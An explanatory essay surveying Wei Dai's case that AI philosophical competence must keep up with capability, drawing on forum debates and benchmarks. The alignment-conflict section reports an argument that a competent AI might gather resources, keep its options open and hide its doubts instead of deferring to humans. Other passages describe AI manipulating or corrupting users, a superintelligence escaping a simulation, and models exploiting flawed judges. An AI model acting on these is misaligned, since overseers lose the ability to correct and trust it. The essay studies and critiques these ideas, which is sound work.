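# Wei Dai's case that philosophical progress must keep ahead of AI capability

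## The argument and why a good future might depend on philosophy

Wei Dai is a computer engineer and independent researcher who has argued for more than two decades that a good outcome from advanced artificial intelligence depends on philosophy. People who build very powerful AI will have to answer, or let the AI answer, questions about ethics, consciousness and rational choice that nobody yet knows how to answer reliably. Dai thinks wrong answers could waste most of the future's potential value, and therefore wants AI development to slow down while philosophy catches up. Dai makes this case mainly in posts and comments on LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning and AI risk, and on the related Alignment Forum and Effective Altruism Forum.

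Outside these circles Dai is better known for cryptography. In *Trying to understand my own cognitive edge* (2025), Dai lists among past work Crypto++, an open-source encryption library from 1995, and b-money, a 1998 design for a digital currency on a shared public ledger that predates Bitcoin. Dai was worried about AI before working on either. As a first-year computer science student, Dai read Vernor Vinge's novel *A Fire Upon the Deep*, began to fear an eventual AI takeover, and went into cryptography, reasoning that stronger network security would help indirectly.

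*Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* (2023) describes the later stages of Dai's thinking, with a rough age for each. At twenty Dai was interested in probability theory, particularly Bayesian updating, the rule for revising degrees of belief as evidence comes in. That left puzzles about what to believe if copies of oneself exist or if one's memory has gaps. At twenty-five Dai turned to decision theory, the study of how to choose well under uncertainty, hoping to find out where probability comes from. One result was updateless decision theory, in which an agent commits to the best overall policy instead of revising its beliefs first and then choosing, so the puzzles about copies no longer arise. Dai does not think anyone has fully solved decision theory. Because decision theory comes from philosophers doing philosophy, by thirty-five Dai was asking what exactly philosophers are doing and whether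 an AI could do it well.

### Terms and premises

In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019), Dai uses "philosophy" broadly to mean what people do when they try to answer confusing questions, or questions for which they have no established method. Whether a question is philosophical therefore depends more on the state of knowledge than on which university department studies it. The motion of the planets, for example, was a philosophical question until physics provided a method for answering it. Metaphilosophy is the study of how philosophical reasoning works and when to trust its results. Dai explains in the comments that "solving" metaphilosophy would mean understanding what people do when they do philosophy at least as well as people now understand doing mathematics or science.

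Philosophical competence is the ability of a person or an AI to reach correct or well-justified answers to philosophical questions. Capability is what an AI system can do, especially in tasks such as coding, mathematics and science, where people can check whether it succeeded. An AI can be strong in one and weak in the other. Dai's example from 2010 is an ideal reasoner that updates its beliefs perfectly, always picks the action with the highest expected payoff, and starts from the "universal prior", which assigns an initial probability to every hypothesis a computer program could express. Such a machine might count as highly intelligent, but if the prior were mistaken, it could never discover the mistake, because it would use that prior to interpret everything it learned.

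With these terms the argument runs as follows:

1. A good long-term future requires right answers to hard philosophical questions.
2. Nobody knows how to make an AI answer those questions reliably.
3. Humans, meanwhile, are not safe judges of the answers or safe overseers of AI.
4. By default, AI speeds up technology more than it speeds up philosophy.
5. So AI capability should advance more slowly, to let philosophy catch up.

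This list is a reconstruction, since Dai made the case in pieces over more than two decades. *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* (2025), Dai's own index to the work, sorts the posts by problem and does not combine them into a proof. The third premise is clearest in *The Long (Self-)Correction* (2026), where Dai writes that humans cannot safely serve as builders, overseers or models for powerful AI. The fourth comes from a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, where Dai adds that AI might even slow philosophy down by producing persuasive bad arguments. On the conclusion, Dai writes in *Wei Dai's Shortform*, a thread of brief notes, that some of the risks probably need a pause of several decades.

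"Philosophy must outpace capability" is also a summary, not Dai's slogan. In 2018 Dai asked for AIs whose philosophical competence "scales with their other intellectual abilities", which means it should keep up with capability rather than outpace it. This was still being discussed in June 2026, when the research group Forethought interviewed Dai on topics including whether the philosophical and strategic competence of leading AI systems must lag dangerously behind their skill in coding, mathematics and science.

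The argument depends heavily on its first premise, because if a good future is possible without hard philosophy, it matters much less that AI is bad at philosophy.

### What a philosophical mistake could cost

One example is the question of which beings count morally. Dai's own examples of doubtful cases are insects and reinforcement-learning algorithms, which are programs that learn from reward and penalty. Suppose a civilisation with advanced AI spreads across many star systems and fills its computers with software minds, some to do work and some because happy lives seem worth creating. Whether this is good depends on whether those minds feel anything. The civilisation may run billions of suffering workers because it wrongly thinks they feel nothing, or it may fill whole planets with computers meant to produce happiness when the software on them feels nothing. The software could behave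 identically in both cases, so watching it would not expose the error. Without better philosophy, a more capable AI would only carry out the mistake faster.

Even if the civilisation knew which minds are conscious, it would still have to decide what kinds of lives to create. A commenter on Dai's 2025 index suggested settling distant colonies with humans to avoid waste, but even this cautious-sounding choice assumes an answer to that philosophical question. Another commenter replied that, if welfare is what matters, the best use of resources probably involves either fewer minds much larger than ours or a huge number of much smaller ones. Human-sized minds would be best only by coincidence, whichever of the popular theories of population ethics (the study of how many beings should exist, and how well off) turns out to be right.

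Some of these bets cannot be undone. A commenter on *The Long (Self-)Correction* imagines a civilisation that decides happiness is the only good and sends out probes to convert the universe into "hedonium", matter that does nothing except feel pleasure. This turns out not to be what the civilisation wanted, but there may be no one left to notice. In the same discussion, Dai thinks it plausible, though far from certain, that enough competent reflection can eventually answer questions about what people really value. He wants humanity to find out before it makes irreversible choices.

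Dai cites the philosopher William MacAskill, who estimated in *What We Owe the Future* that the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, is under 1% of what it could be. The estimate supports the view that survival alone is not enough, but it does not separate the shortfall caused by philosophical error from that caused by other things, such as greed or war.

In *Beyond Astronomical Waste* (2018), Dai suggests that the value lost if the resources of our universe go unused, known as "astronomical waste", may be only a small part of what is at stake. Our universe might be a simulation running on a computer in a bigger universe with far more resources. Dai thinks many such simulations are likely if the physicist Max Tegmark is right that every mathematical structure exists. If so, a superintelligence descended from us might get out by exploiting a flaw in the computer or in the psychology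 of whoever runs it, or because the simulators are kind or want someone to talk to. We might have influence even outside a simulation, since very intelligent beings elsewhere could perhaps work out what we would decide and act on it.

Our descendants could go wrong at every step. They could fail to think of the possibility, miscalculate its expected value, misjudge how to value the alien things they would find there, or choose the wrong way to exert influence. No experiment seems able to correct these mistakes. Dai therefore asks for AI that can correct its users' philosophical errors instead of merely deferring to them.

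The argument may look like a version of Pascal's Mugging, the thought experiment in which a stranger gets you to hand over your wallet by promising a reward so vast that even a tiny chance of it seems to justify paying. Dai is unsure whether the comparison holds, and thinks a solution to the mugging might also show that we should not try to leave our simulation. Dai's practical advice, however, is only that humanity should get into a position to find out. This reply seems fair, but if the huge numbers are suspect, they cannot also be used to show that philosophy deserves priority over other work. The numbers also matter most to total utilitarians, who want to maximise the sum of welfare, and Dai attributes the concern to "the total utilitarian in me". Someone whose concern levels off as the numbers grow has much less reason to care about richer universes. The case of the software minds supports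 the premise better, because it depends on neither huge numbers nor total utilitarianism.

### Whether "pretty good" needs less

Dai stated the first premise most directly in a short February 2019 post, *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*. A LessWrong commenter, William_S, asked whether Dai was conflating an optimal future with a "pretty good" one that avoids disasters and contains happy lives. An optimal future might require answers that take thousands of years to find, while a pretty good one might need far less.

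Dai granted a significant chance of this. For example, if influencing larger universes is impossible or not worthwhile, humanity loses nothing by never solving that problem. But Dai thought it unwise to rely on such luck when the aim is to minimise existential risk, the risk of permanently destroying humanity's potential. Dai also guessed that the philosophical work would take at least a hundred years, which for planning purposes differs little from thousands.

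William_S agreed that the larger stakes justified more effort on philosophy, because humanity risks losing a great deal of value without it. But William_S did not think the stakes showed that attempts at a pretty good future are doomed unless philosophy makes enormous progress. Dai then asked about a second argument, that AI may corrupt the values of the people it serves, and said that much more philosophical progress was one of the few remedies he could see.

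I think the distinction William_S drew is real, and it gives the premise a weaker and a stronger reading. On the weaker reading, philosophical failure means we get a worse future than we could have had. On the stronger reading, it makes the future bad by ordinary standards. To defend the stronger reading, Dai has to rely on the third premise, that human judgment is unsafe.

Another commenter, writing under *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy*, defended the modest target more aggressively. They argued that ordinary decent humanist values are good enough, and that much of the danger of truly terrible futures comes from people who try to maximise the good. The software minds are a problem for this position, because decent humanists who had never thought of software as a possible victim could do it great harm with a clear conscience. Any plan to hold on to present-day values has the same problem.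 A commenter on *The Long (Self-)Correction* suggested such a plan but conceded that if past civilisations had done the same, they would have locked in the obedience of wives to husbands.

Still, modesty has some advantages. Ending poverty requires no theory of consciousness, and a society that avoids drastic steps keeps its chance to correct mistakes. But it is doubtful whether a civilisation with very powerful technology would stay modest for long, especially if its members compete.

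### Five routes to the right answers

In *Metaphilosophical Mysteries* (2010), Dai saw only two options for anyone hoping to build "Friendly AI", the usual name at the time for AI that reliably benefits humanity. People could solve most of the outstanding problems of philosophy themselves, or they could solve metaphilosophy and program an AI to do the rest. They had decades to do either. Dai was not optimistic, but he judged metaphilosophy slightly easier, or at least less explored.

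Dai offered the history of ideas about probability as evidence of philosophical progress. People started with no concept of probability, learned to analyse gambles, and then developed subjective probability, Bayesian updating and the universal prior. They then realised that the last two were probably wrong or incomplete. This is real progress, but it took centuries, and the latest step undid part of the earlier work.

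By 2019 the list had grown to five routes. The first is to solve all the important philosophical problems in advance and program the solutions into the AI. Humanity has worked on some of these problems for thousands of years without reaching final answers, and any undetected error in the solutions would be built into the AI.

The metaphilosophy option from 2010 is to program in a method instead of a set of answers, which would avoid the need to foresee every question. But metaphilosophy is itself a philosophical problem, so an AI that is weak at philosophy may help little with it. In 2023 Dai reported making little progress alone and finding virtually nobody else working on it.

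A third possibility is for AI to learn philosophical reasoning from humans, or to consult simulations of them. Dai describes an unnamed acquaintance who expects the first advanced AI to gain a big lead, upload human minds into computers and then defer to the uploads on philosophical questions. That plan depends on the AI gaining that lead and already being aligned. If AI instead learns by imitating humans, it copies a process nobody understands, and the copy may fail on kinds of questions nobody thought to test.

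Other people suggested the last two routes, which made Dai slightly more optimistic. In one, humanity stops technological progress after AI arrives but before colonising space, and spends thousands or millions of years on the problems. This period is known as the long reflection. Every major power would have to keep to the agreement for longer than any government has lasted.

The remaining route relies on corrigible AI, meaning AI that accepts correction and shutdown from the people it serves, and it depends on the most conditions. The AI must actually be corrigible. Some users must care about getting philosophy right. Their AIs must keep them safe and win them a fair share of the universe until they succeed. There must be enough such users to make the future mostly good, and ignorance must not cause a disaster in the meantime. Dai attaches no probabilities to these conditions, but if each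 of the five had an independent 80% chance of holding, the chance of all five holding would be only about a third. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah was nevertheless most hopeful about this route. Dai's main worry was that AI could change what its users value, deliberately or by accident, before they had worked anything out.

Only one of the five routes has to succeed, so five poor chances can add up to a decent one. Dai's pessimism therefore depends on the failures having common causes. The post names three such causes, which are competitive pressure, the difficulty of coordination and the weaknesses of human judgment. A race between AI developers, for instance, would cut short the work of solving philosophy in advance and disrupt a long reflection.

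Another LessWrong commenter, Shmi, objected that outside mathematics, an argument that there are only so many ways to do something usually shows a lack of imagination. Dai answered that the list contained only the routes Dai and others had thought of so far, but suggested that when people work on a problem for some time and every plausible approach looks hard, that is evidence that the problem is hard. Shmi agreed that it was some evidence and gave quantum gravity as an example. Physicists in the 1950s and 1960s expected to solve it as they had solved electromagnetism, but half a century later they had made little progress.

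Dai had also asked for comparable arguments that people could check in hindsight, and Shmi offered a good counterexample. The equations of quantum electrodynamics, the theory of how light and matter interact, appear to break down at extremely high energies, a defect called the Landau pole. According to Shmi, Soviet physicists rejected the whole approach for years because of it. The theory still became the most precise in physics, without anyone repairing its foundations. Shmi suspected that AI alignment could likewise make adequate progress while many philosophical difficulties remained open.

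The objection counts against anyone who treats the list as complete, since it had already grown from three routes to five. The physics comparison is weaker than it looks, because physicists could trust a theory with shaky foundations when its predictions kept matching experiments to many decimal places. Nobody has a comparable experiment to test whether a software mind suffers.

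## What philosophical reasoning is and whether AI can learn it

Dai's second premise is that nobody knows how to make an AI answer philosophical questions reliably. One reason is that nobody knows how humans do it. In 2010, *Metaphilosophical Mysteries* raised two puzzles: why evolution produced any philosophical ability in humans, and whether an intelligent mind could lack it.

Natural selection favours traits that help an animal survive and reproduce, and a talent for finding flaws in theories of probability would have done little for a forager. Dai would have expected human progress in philosophy to be close to zero, yet there has been some. As for a mind without the ability, Dai's example is the ideal reasoner with a mistaken universal prior. The rule for Bayesian updating shows why it can never find the mistake:

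P(h | e) = P(e | h) × P(h) / P(e)

P(h) is the probability the reasoner gave hypothesis h beforehand, P(e | h) is how strongly h predicts the evidence e, and P(e) is how likely the evidence was overall. Under the universal prior, any hypothesis that no computer program can express starts at P(h) = 0 and stays there, because zero times anything is zero. If the world contains a process that no program can reproduce, the reasoner will fit longer and longer programs to the evidence forever. A human might start to suspect the method. Dai adds that nobody could correct the machine by argument, because it would not try to answer the question of how one ought to reason.

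Dai had three possible explanations for the human ability to do philosophy and no way to choose between them. The ability may be nearly universal among possible minds, with the ideal reasoner as a rare exception. Evolution may have produced it as a side effect of selecting for something else. Or it may be rare, and humans got lucky. If nearly all capable minds can do philosophy, developers will build AI that can do it without trying to. If the ability was a side effect, a lot depends on whether training in coding and mathematics has the same side effect.

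In *Can AI do philosophy?* (2026), a guest post for Forethought, Bentham's Bulldog finds the same history encouraging, because evolution produced some philosophical ability without selecting for it, whereas AI developers can aim for it directly. The inference is reasonable if the ability was a side effect of general intelligence, but poor if humans got it by luck. The human case can't settle which is true, because only a species that had the ability would be asking the question.

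### Confusion and endless debate

*Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019) connects philosophy with distributional shift, in which a machine learning system meets inputs unlike those it was trained on. The system often fails on such inputs but still gives an answer, which Dai describes as essentially random. Humans sometimes notice that a case is strange and feel confused instead. Dai's example is the question of whether torturing one person is worse than putting a speck of dust in the eye of each of a vast number of people. Everyday moral habits give no clear answer, and people who notice this can stop and reason about it.

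One commenter thought ordinary statistics could account for confusion. If a coin lands heads a thousand times and then tails, a Bayesian reasoner becomes less sure of the coin's bias and explores more before betting again. That seems right for coins, but this reasoner was already considering the correct hypothesis. In philosophical cases, people often don't have the right hypothesis yet, or aren't sure what the question means.

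According to Dai, philosophy may be able to solve any kind of problem, but very slowly. A person can spend a lifetime on one question without becoming very confident in the answer. Dai therefore thinks it makes sense to use philosophy to find faster methods, as people did when they worked out how to do science instead of settling each scientific question by philosophical argument.

In mathematics, finding a proof may take centuries, but once someone has it, others can check it and the debate ends. A philosophical claim needs an argument for which there is a good reply to every objection, a good reply to every objection to that reply, and so on. Dai suspects that no fixed number of rounds of objection and reply would settle all philosophical questions. This is an analogy with computational complexity theory, which classifies problems by how hard they are to solve, and Dai does not offer it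 as a theorem.

Dai also compares philosophy to a machine described by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. An ordinary Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer, solves a problem by writing an answer and halting. Schmidhuber's general Turing machine can revise its answer. It counts as solving the problem if its answer eventually stops changing and is correct, even if the machine never halts.

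For example, such a machine can work out whether another program ever finishes running. It writes "no", runs the program, and changes the answer to "yes" if the program finishes. Its final answer is always right, but someone who sees "no" can't tell whether it is final. Dai sees philosophy as similar, since a new argument can always overturn a view that seemed secure.

If such a machine were the only way to solve important problems, its owners would want to find out how it works and build more of them. If they couldn't, they would protect the one they had, which is roughly the reasoning behind a long reflection. They could also train an AI to imitate it, but the machine may have internal states that its output doesn't reveal.

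### Proposing, evaluating and changing one's mind

Dai divides philosophical reasoning into three activities to show why it is hard to imitate. People propose ideas, arguments and objections. They evaluate those already proposed. Past arguments also change people's hidden mental state, which affects what they propose next and how they judge it.

The theory that knowledge is justified true belief looks good until someone describes a person who reads the correct time off a clock that stopped exactly twelve hours ago. The person's belief is true and they have good reason for it, but few people would call it knowledge. A philosopher who accepts this counterexample gives up the theory. From then on, they also look for cases of lucky true belief and trust neat definitions less.

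Dai thinks machine learning might capture how philosophers evaluate arguments. People can rate arguments, a system can learn to predict the ratings, and a search can then look for the arguments that score highest. But the search may turn up adversarial examples, which are inputs that make a learned system give a badly wrong output. Proposing new ideas is harder to learn because good ones are rare, so there is little to train on. The changes in a philosopher's mind are harder still to learn because nobody can observe them.

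Dai allows that evaluation plus search might work, but he worries about the long run, because an evaluator that never changes keeps its trainers' standards, including any mistakes they had not yet found.

This picture predates modern chatbots and now seems a little too pessimistic about AI's ability to propose ideas. Language models learn from whole books of philosophy, arguments as well as conclusions, and they produce new objections on request. The hidden state is a better reason for doubt, because published philosophy mostly records what people concluded and much less of how their judgment changed along the way.

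### How well AI evaluates arguments

The best measurements of AI philosophical ability mostly test how well models evaluate arguments. For *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) collected 951 critiques of short texts on subjects such as ethics, decision theory and AI safety. Human experts rated each critique, and the researchers compared these ratings with those given by AI models. This method doesn't require knowing whether, say, utilitarianism is true, because people who disagree about that can still agree that a particular objection is bad.

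One text claims to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline; all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true; therefore Bertie ought to marry Madeline. A critique objects that the first premise already contains an "ought". This is a mistake, because the first premise only reports what she believes, and the moral claim comes in with the second. Three human raters scored the critique at 0, 0 and 0.05 out of 1. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9 and praised its insight.

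Models have improved since. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, combine three tests into a score from 0, for random guessing, to 100:

| Test | Weight | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| LMCA | 60% | Agreement with expert ratings of arguments |
| ACCoRD | 20% | Logical consistency of a model's stated beliefs and preferences |
| DTBench | 20% | Correct answers to 407 questions in decision theory |

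On the consistency test, for instance, a model should never give "A and B" a higher probability than "A" alone. In August 2026 the top model, Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6. Scores had risen roughly linearly since late 2024. The practical ceiling is about 91 because human ratings are noisy. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, reports that even ideal judgments on the argument test would have a correlation of only about 0.85 with the experts' judgments.

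AI is improving fairly quickly at evaluating arguments. But a high score shows agreement with a small group of raters, one of whom, Emery Cooper, rated nearly every argument. If an AI judged arguments better than the raters do, its disagreements with them would count as errors. A model's judgments can also be perfectly consistent but wrong.

The earlier dataset also gives some support to Dai's worry about search. To find hard cases, Cooper and colleagues had language models write many critiques, let the best AI judges rate them, and kept some that the judges had wrongly rated highly. Existing language models were evidently enough to find bad arguments that fooled the best judges of the time. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* (2026) reports that simple fine-tuning, a round of extra training, can bring out a model's ability to evaluate such arguments, and suggests using the method to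 develop reward models. A reward model scores an AI's outputs during training, so the AI learns to produce whatever scores well and can exploit any flaw in the judge.

None of these benchmarks measures original philosophy, and there is no good measure of it yet. The *AI Philosophy Competition*, which closed to entries on 31 October 2026, may help. Entrants submitted essays written mainly by AI. Philosophers including David Chalmers and Hilary Greaves will judge them, and results are due at the end of January. The rules allow some human guidance, so a good essay won't show how much the AI could have done alone.

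### Whether people would notice the mistakes

A commenter on the 2019 post was more hopeful about imitation. People could build better and better models of philosophical reasoning and test them against each other and against human reasoning held back from training. If the models kept agreeing as they improved, people could choose actions that most models rated acceptable and none rated disastrous, even if the models' answers were not identical.

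Dai replied that such tests would miss any class of problems that nobody yet knew existed. He preferred to understand philosophical reasoning directly, or to give a group of excellent researchers a safe place to work without time pressure. Agreement between models is good evidence only if they make different mistakes, and models that learned from the same human texts may well make some of the same ones.

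In a 2024 discussion on LessWrong, another commenter asked why philosophical incompetence needed special attention. The commenter argued that AI would probably learn philosophy from the existing literature and human feedback. If it didn't, people would notice and not give it power, just as nobody would employ an AI mathematician that was bad at mathematics. The commenter saw philosophy that merely looks good as one case of a general problem, like economic policy that merely looks good.

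Dai answered that a society can probably recover from bad economic policy, but that people may not know how to resist bad arguments from a persuasive AI. The comparison with mathematics also overlooks that a patient reader can find the error in a false proof, whereas someone who shares an AI's philosophical blind spot will see nothing wrong. People would notice if a system were crudely incompetent, and probably wouldn't trust it. The dangerous system is one that reasons about as well as its judges on familiar questions but fails on new ones.

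A general theory of philosophy may not be necessary. In a later exchange, a commenter asked Dai which specific problems require one, since a closer look may show that a known method applies to some confusing problems. The history of probability somewhat supports this, because people learned to analyse particular gambles long before they had a general theory of probability.

Dai responded with a scenario in which a superintelligent AI that is otherwise aligned has to decide quickly which alliances to join, how to respond to threats, whether to modify itself, and how to treat other AIs. Many of these decisions involve philosophy, and the AI's user may be too slow or too confused to help. The problems might arrive too quickly to solve one at a time.

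### Learning from questions that have checkable answers

Bentham's Bulldog estimates, without specifying a date, about a 60% chance that humanity could in principle build AIs that find the right answers to important moral questions. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, partly persuaded by Dai, gave only a 30 or 40% chance that a superintelligence that does what its developers intend would avoid philosophical catastrophe without special effort to make it competent. Both estimates could be right, because the first is about what is possible and the second is about what would happen by default.

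In one of the blogger's proposals, human philosophers grade AIs on the quality of their reasoning, whether or not they agree with the conclusions. Developers use the grades to improve the AIs, which then grade the next generation, and so on. This relies on people's ability to recognise better philosophy than they can produce. For example, many readers can see that Derek Parfit was a very good moral philosopher without being able to match him.

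Recognising good philosophy may not remain easier than producing it at higher levels of ability. Checking that a chess move is the best one is no easier than finding it, and a LessWrong commenter suggested that philosophy could be similar. Bentham's Bulldog concedes this kind of limit, and also that an ideal Kantian and an ideal utilitarian might reason equally well and never agree. Early mistakes are also a problem, because if the first human graders are too fond of elegant arguments, they will pass that taste on to later stages.

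The blogger finds a plan from the researcher Carl Shulman more promising. Developers would train several superintelligent AIs with different "epistemic constitutions", or rules for forming beliefs. One might give more weight to intuition, another to simple theories. The developers would test the AIs in mathematics, science and forecasting, where people can check the answers. The AI with the best record would then answer the philosophical questions, or several of the best could pool their views.

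*Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* (2026) quotes a June 2023 remark in which Dai had already expressed doubt about such ideas. Dai argued that people understand how science works much better than how philosophy works, and that the methods look different on the surface, so it would be suspicious if the same AI techniques happened to suit both. When someone pointed out that Dai was good at both philosophy and programming, Dai answered that cryptography is full of intelligent, careful people, most of whom are not especially good philosophers. Dai thought something else seemed necessary, perhaps good philosophical intuitions, but could not say much about what it is.

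A more specific problem with Shulman's plan is that the tests can separate two constitutions only where the difference affects checkable answers. Suppose two AIs forecast equally well, but one trusts intuitions about particular moral cases and the other trusts general moral principles. They would tie on every test but could still give opposite advice about creating new minds. The plan would at least weed out AIs that reason badly in general.

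The evidence on whether skills carry over is mixed. In 2025 Cooper and colleagues compared models with and without "thinking", meaning extended reasoning before answering. Thinking made little difference to how well the models judged arguments, and sometimes made them worse. The researchers' best guess was that companies train this ability mainly on mathematics and coding, and that it doesn't generalise to philosophy. Yet OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3-pro, which also reason at length, came top of the same ranking. That may be because they are better models overall, so their ranking is weak evidence for or against Shulman's plan.

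Timothy Williamson, a former Wykeham Professor of Logic at Oxford, rejects the sharp distinction that Dai relies on. *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* explains that he regards philosophy as a science, though not a natural one. In his view, its methods differ from those of other sciences no more than those sciences' methods differ from each other, and it advances through the small contributions of thousands of people. If he is right, an AI that can automate the other sciences should be able to automate philosophy. The post's author had leaned towards Williamson six months earlier but now thinks, without much confidence, that Dai is more likely to be right.

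A commenter on the post asks why nobody has formalised philosophy if it is just another science. Logic and set theory do this for mathematics, and Solomonoff induction, which applies Bayesian updating to the universal prior, does it imperfectly for science. Another LessWrong commenter focuses on feedback. An AI that decides quantum mechanics is false will soon fail at something, but an AI that adopts a terrible moral theory may succeed at everything it tries. The difference in feedback seems more important, since it would remain even if philosophers and physicists reasoned in exactly the same way.

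### Philosophy in a human way

Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic, takes a more relaxed view in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026). He agrees with Dai that philosophy is closely tied to distributional shift, because people use philosophy to extend their concepts to unfamiliar cases. But he doubts there is always a correct way to extend them. Whether it is acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments, for example, may depend on how humans in particular develop their moral ideas. An AI would then have to learn a human way of reasoning, much as someone learns a culture.

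Carlsmith expects that sufficiently advanced AI will eventually be capable of reasoning about philosophy as humans would want. He worries more about whether it will be disposed to reason that way. Still, he denies that humanity must solve philosophy now, or "meta-solve" it by finding a procedure that is sure to work. In his view, people need AIs that follow instructions and do not go rogue, and those AIs can help with the next steps. An AI does not need sophisticated philosophy to recognise that it should not kill everyone, and it can often ask when it is unsure about a harder question.

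This is a good answer to anyone who thinks all of philosophy must come first. It works less well in Dai's scenario of fast decisions, where asking may not help. Carlsmith himself names manipulation as a case that cannot wait. A superintelligence will be able to influence people in ways they cannot understand, and it will have to judge which of those ways count as manipulation. People will face this problem as soon as they use such systems for research, including research on how to make AI reason well.

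If Carlsmith is right that ethics depends partly on human habits of thought, Shulman's plan also gets harder, because success in physics or forecasting gives an AI no particular reason to develop moral ideas the way humans would.

### Whether alignment training gets in the way

In *A conflict between AI alignment and philosophical competence* (2025), Dai raises a problem that would arise even if AI could learn philosophy well. Philosophers have not settled metaethics, the study of what values are and whether moral claims can be true, so a competent AI should be uncertain about it. The AI must then take seriously some views on which doing what humans want is not always right. If there are objective moral truths, for example, humans may be mistaken about them, and perhaps the AI ought to follow those truths instead.

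Dai concludes that a philosophically competent AI could not be completely sure that it should serve humans. It might prefer to gather resources and keep its options open until it knew more, which is roughly what he thinks a wise human should do. Alignment training would discourage such thoughts, which could suppress or distort the AI's reasoning. The AI might decide that there are no moral truths because that view causes the least trouble, profess uncertainty but never apply it to its own values, or hide its doubts. Corrigible AI raises a similar difficulty, since it would have to accept correction from people who understand the issues less well than it does.

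Apart from a lasting pause in AI development, Dai's main hope had been AI that is both aligned and good at philosophy. The argument made him less hopeful, though he was unsure how much weight to give it. It works only if an AI's philosophical beliefs can affect its behaviour, which seems plausible for current designs. Its inference from doubt to disobedience is weaker. A judge who is unsure whether the law is just can still apply it, believing that judges who follow their own theories do more harm. An AI could accept human control for a similar reason without pretending to be certain.

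There is little direct evidence on whether safety training makes models worse at questioning accepted ideas. Cooper and colleagues had worried that it might, but in their ranking the newer and generally stronger models mostly judged arguments better. Any harm was too small to reverse that trend. To measure it properly, someone would have to compare the same model before and after alignment training, on questions about its own values.

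A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum suggested dividing the work. One system would do philosophical research with no sense of itself as an agent. Another would use that research to plan on behalf of people or institutions. Simple tools that need no philosophical skill would carry out instructions. The commenter was unsure whether the conflict would return in some other form.

The division could help with the research system, which would not have to obey anyone and so would have less reason to avoid awkward conclusions. The planning system poses a harder problem. To use the research well, it must understand it, including any argument that its own instructions are wrong. If it doesn't, the people in charge will have to decide which conclusions to act on, and they may be no better at philosophy than before.

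## Why humans may not be safe overseers

Dai's third premise is that relying on human judgment until AI can answer philosophical questions reliably is less safe than it sounds. He argues that powerful AI will put people in situations that their judgment never developed to handle, and he calls the resulting failures "human safety problems". He described them in two short posts from December 2018, *Three AI Safety Related Ideas* and *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety*.

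Both neglected problems involve value corruption, a change in a person's values that the person would reject after good reflection. AI may cause it by accident while trying to help, or somebody may use AI to cause it on purpose.

### Corruption by accident

AI could give people so much power so quickly that their moral development can't keep up, which Dai compares to the saying that power corrupts. It could also invent things that part of human motivation can't resist, like stronger versions of addictive video games and social media. Even an AI trying to help with a moral question could produce an argument that is wrong but extremely persuasive.

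Even an AI that only tries to find out what someone most wants can do damage. Suppose it proposes options, observes which ones the person approves of, and searches for options that score higher still. A simple formula shows the difficulty:

A(x) = V(x) + e(x)

How much a person approves of an option when they see it can differ from how much they would approve of it after good reflection. The AI observes only the first, so its search favours both good options and options that people badly overrate. If a thousand options are equally good and people's errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the option that looks best will on average look about 3.2 units better than it is. With a million options the gap grows to about 4.9. If people also make bigger mistakes about stranger options, a wide search will tend to end at a strange option that is in effect an adversarial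 example for a human being.

One LessWrong commenter wondered whether an aligned superintelligence would avoid corrupting its user, since it would share the user's dislike of corruption and be clever enough to foresee it. Dai replied that many users don't worry about corruption, and that under some alignment schemes their AIs would worry no more than they do. Even if the user does worry, the AI will face choices that it can't settle alone, and it may not know how to ask the user without influencing the answer. A very cautious AI will do nothing or choose poor options that seem safe, while a less cautious one may corrupt the user despite trying hard not to.

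Rohin Shah thought it would probably be easy to get a well-motivated AI to see that it should help people understand their values and avoid irreversible, high-impact actions in the meantime. Dai objected that what counts as irreversible depends on one's values. A negative utilitarian, who cares above all about reducing suffering, might think all resources should go towards preventing space colonisation, and that spending them on anything else does permanent harm. An AI with little idea which values are right could therefore see almost any action as irreversible. Shah's rule would still exclude the worst actions, such as killing everyone, which are irreversible on nearly any view. It gives less protection against value corruption, because people whose values have changed may no longer want to change them back.

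### Corruption on purpose

The second problem arises when different groups use their own AIs to spread their values. An attacking group can measure whether its targets start to act on its values, so its AI can try many messages and keep those that work.

The defender has to distinguish manipulation from useful argument, and both change people's minds. Someone who stops eating meat after learning how farms treat animals has been persuaded by a message, but many people would call that learning. A filter that blocked every persuasive message would also block moral progress, and nobody has a reliable test that would let a filter block only manipulation.

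People with simple, fixed values can more easily resist manipulation. Dai's examples are people who only want to maximise the complexity of the universe, its level of technology or the glory of their god. They see no need for further moral development, so they can tell their AIs to block anything that might change their values. Dai can't do the same, because he thinks his own values may need correcting. He also admits he might be willing to manipulate such people, especially if they were trying to manipulate him. So even an AI that faithfully served a thoughtful person could help manipulate others.

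Shah saw deliberate corruption as one case of a broader danger, that competing superintelligent AIs could do terrible things even if each was aligned with its owner. He compared it to the risk of nuclear war and preferred to avoid the situation altogether. Dai answered that AIs might become very good at cooperating, perhaps by merging in a way each side could verify, which would solve much of the broader problem. But the terms of a merger would probably reflect how much power each side had beforehand, and so favour simple values over complex and uncertain ones. Shah (2018), in *Alignment Newsletter 38*, called this plausible but was not confident either way.

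### Evidence from persuasion experiments

Current language models can already change people's opinions. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 participants in Britain, using 19 models and 707 political issues. Training models to persuade made them up to 51% more persuasive, and changing their instructions up to 27%. Using larger models or tailoring messages to the individual mattered less. The models persuaded people largely by giving them a lot of information, and the methods that made them more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. About two-fifths of the immediate effect of conversations with GPT-4o remained a month later.

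This supports Dai's account of the attacker's side. The researchers could measure persuasion and optimise for it, and accuracy fell as a result. But a person who changes their mind about a tax may still have the same values, and none of the participants had an AI to defend them.

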